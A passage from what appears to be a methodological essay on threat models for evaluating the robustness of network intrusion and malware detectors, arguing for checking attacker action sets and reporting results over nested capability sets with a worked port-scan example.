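A narrow action set may leave out what an inventive attacker would do. *DeepChronos* (2026), which presents a detector for multi-stage attacks, tests it only against attackers who do not try to evade it. The paper acknowledges that an attacker could delay, reorder or skip stages, but says that testing this would require a method that preserves the attack's objective and obeys network constraints. This limit is reasonable for a first evaluation, and because the paper states it, readers can see that the detection rates do not cover evasive attackers.

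*FOE-Dreamer* (2026), which trains defences for company networks, gives the attacker six actions: discover machines, compromise them, gain root access, steal data, look for decoys or do nothing. It models a cautious attacker and a hasty one, meant to span the range of sophistication among real attackers. Both choose from the same six actions, so they differ in behaviour but not in ability.

A broad set of allowed changes can include some that a real attacker could not make and still miss others that they could. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) edits scaled features by up to 0.1 and describes its fully informed attacker as an upper bound on vulnerability. At best, that bound covers less informed attackers who make the same small changes. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026), the attack moves 23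 of 29 features towards the average of benign traffic. Its rules forbid negative values, fractional packet or byte counts, and more retransmitted bytes than total bytes, and hold categories such as the protocol fixed. None of the rules depends on who the attacker is, and the paper acknowledges that the resulting traffic may be impossible to send.

More computing doesn't make up for leaving an action out of the set the attacker may use. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of Android malware, ran 379,680 attack evaluations and gave every attacker the same capabilities within each scenario in order to compare their strategies. It presents its success rates as relative to those capabilities and describes finding the strongest set of capabilities as an open problem.

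An evaluator can check the list of actions for omissions by asking someone who hasn't seen it to complete the port scan on the test network with the same account and deadline. If that person uses a method outside the list, the evaluator adds it and tests again. A few such attempts can't prove that the list is complete, but they are a better check than choosing a larger norm budget.

### One set or several nested ones

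Reporting a single set keeps a test cheap and gives one number for comparing detectors. The number is of little use to a company that expects a different attacker. The alternative is to report several sets, each containing the one before. For the port scan, these could be the ordinary user ($A_1$), the user with root access ($A_2$) and the user with root access and the router ($A_3$). With the same starting scans and the same knowledge, the true robust accuracy $R$ can only fall or stay level:

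$$R(A_1) \ge R(A_2) \ge R(A_3).$$

Measured results may not follow this order, because a larger set is harder to search. The evaluator should therefore also count every evasion found in a smaller set in the results for the larger sets that contain it.

Suppose the three results are 80%, 75% and 20%. Root access hardly helps this attacker, but the router helps a great deal, so the company has good reason to protect its routers. Readers need both the 80% and the 20% to see that the detector handles an intruder on a laptop well but is weak at the router.

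Nested sets take more work to test and justify, and a vendor can quote the most flattering result. But results from the smaller sets can be reused for the larger ones. For sets of 16, 40 and 100 variants, this reduces the number of runs from 156 to 100. An evasion by the ordinary user counts against all three sets, and a proof that covers the largest set also covers the smaller ones.

elShehaby and Matrawy propose nested levels of a different kind, ordered by realism. The outermost level allows any edit to the features, the next adds rules between features, the third requires real traffic, and the innermost also requires the attack to keep working. They argue that a defence at an outer level implicitly protects against the more realistic attacks inside it. This holds only if the outer test covers all the traffic in the inner one, and a small norm budget can exclude a slow scan that works.

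Some attackers can't be ranked by strength. Someone with root access only on a laptop can change what it sends, while someone who controls only the router can delay other machines' traffic. Neither can do everything the other can, so the evaluator can't infer one result from the other and has to report both.
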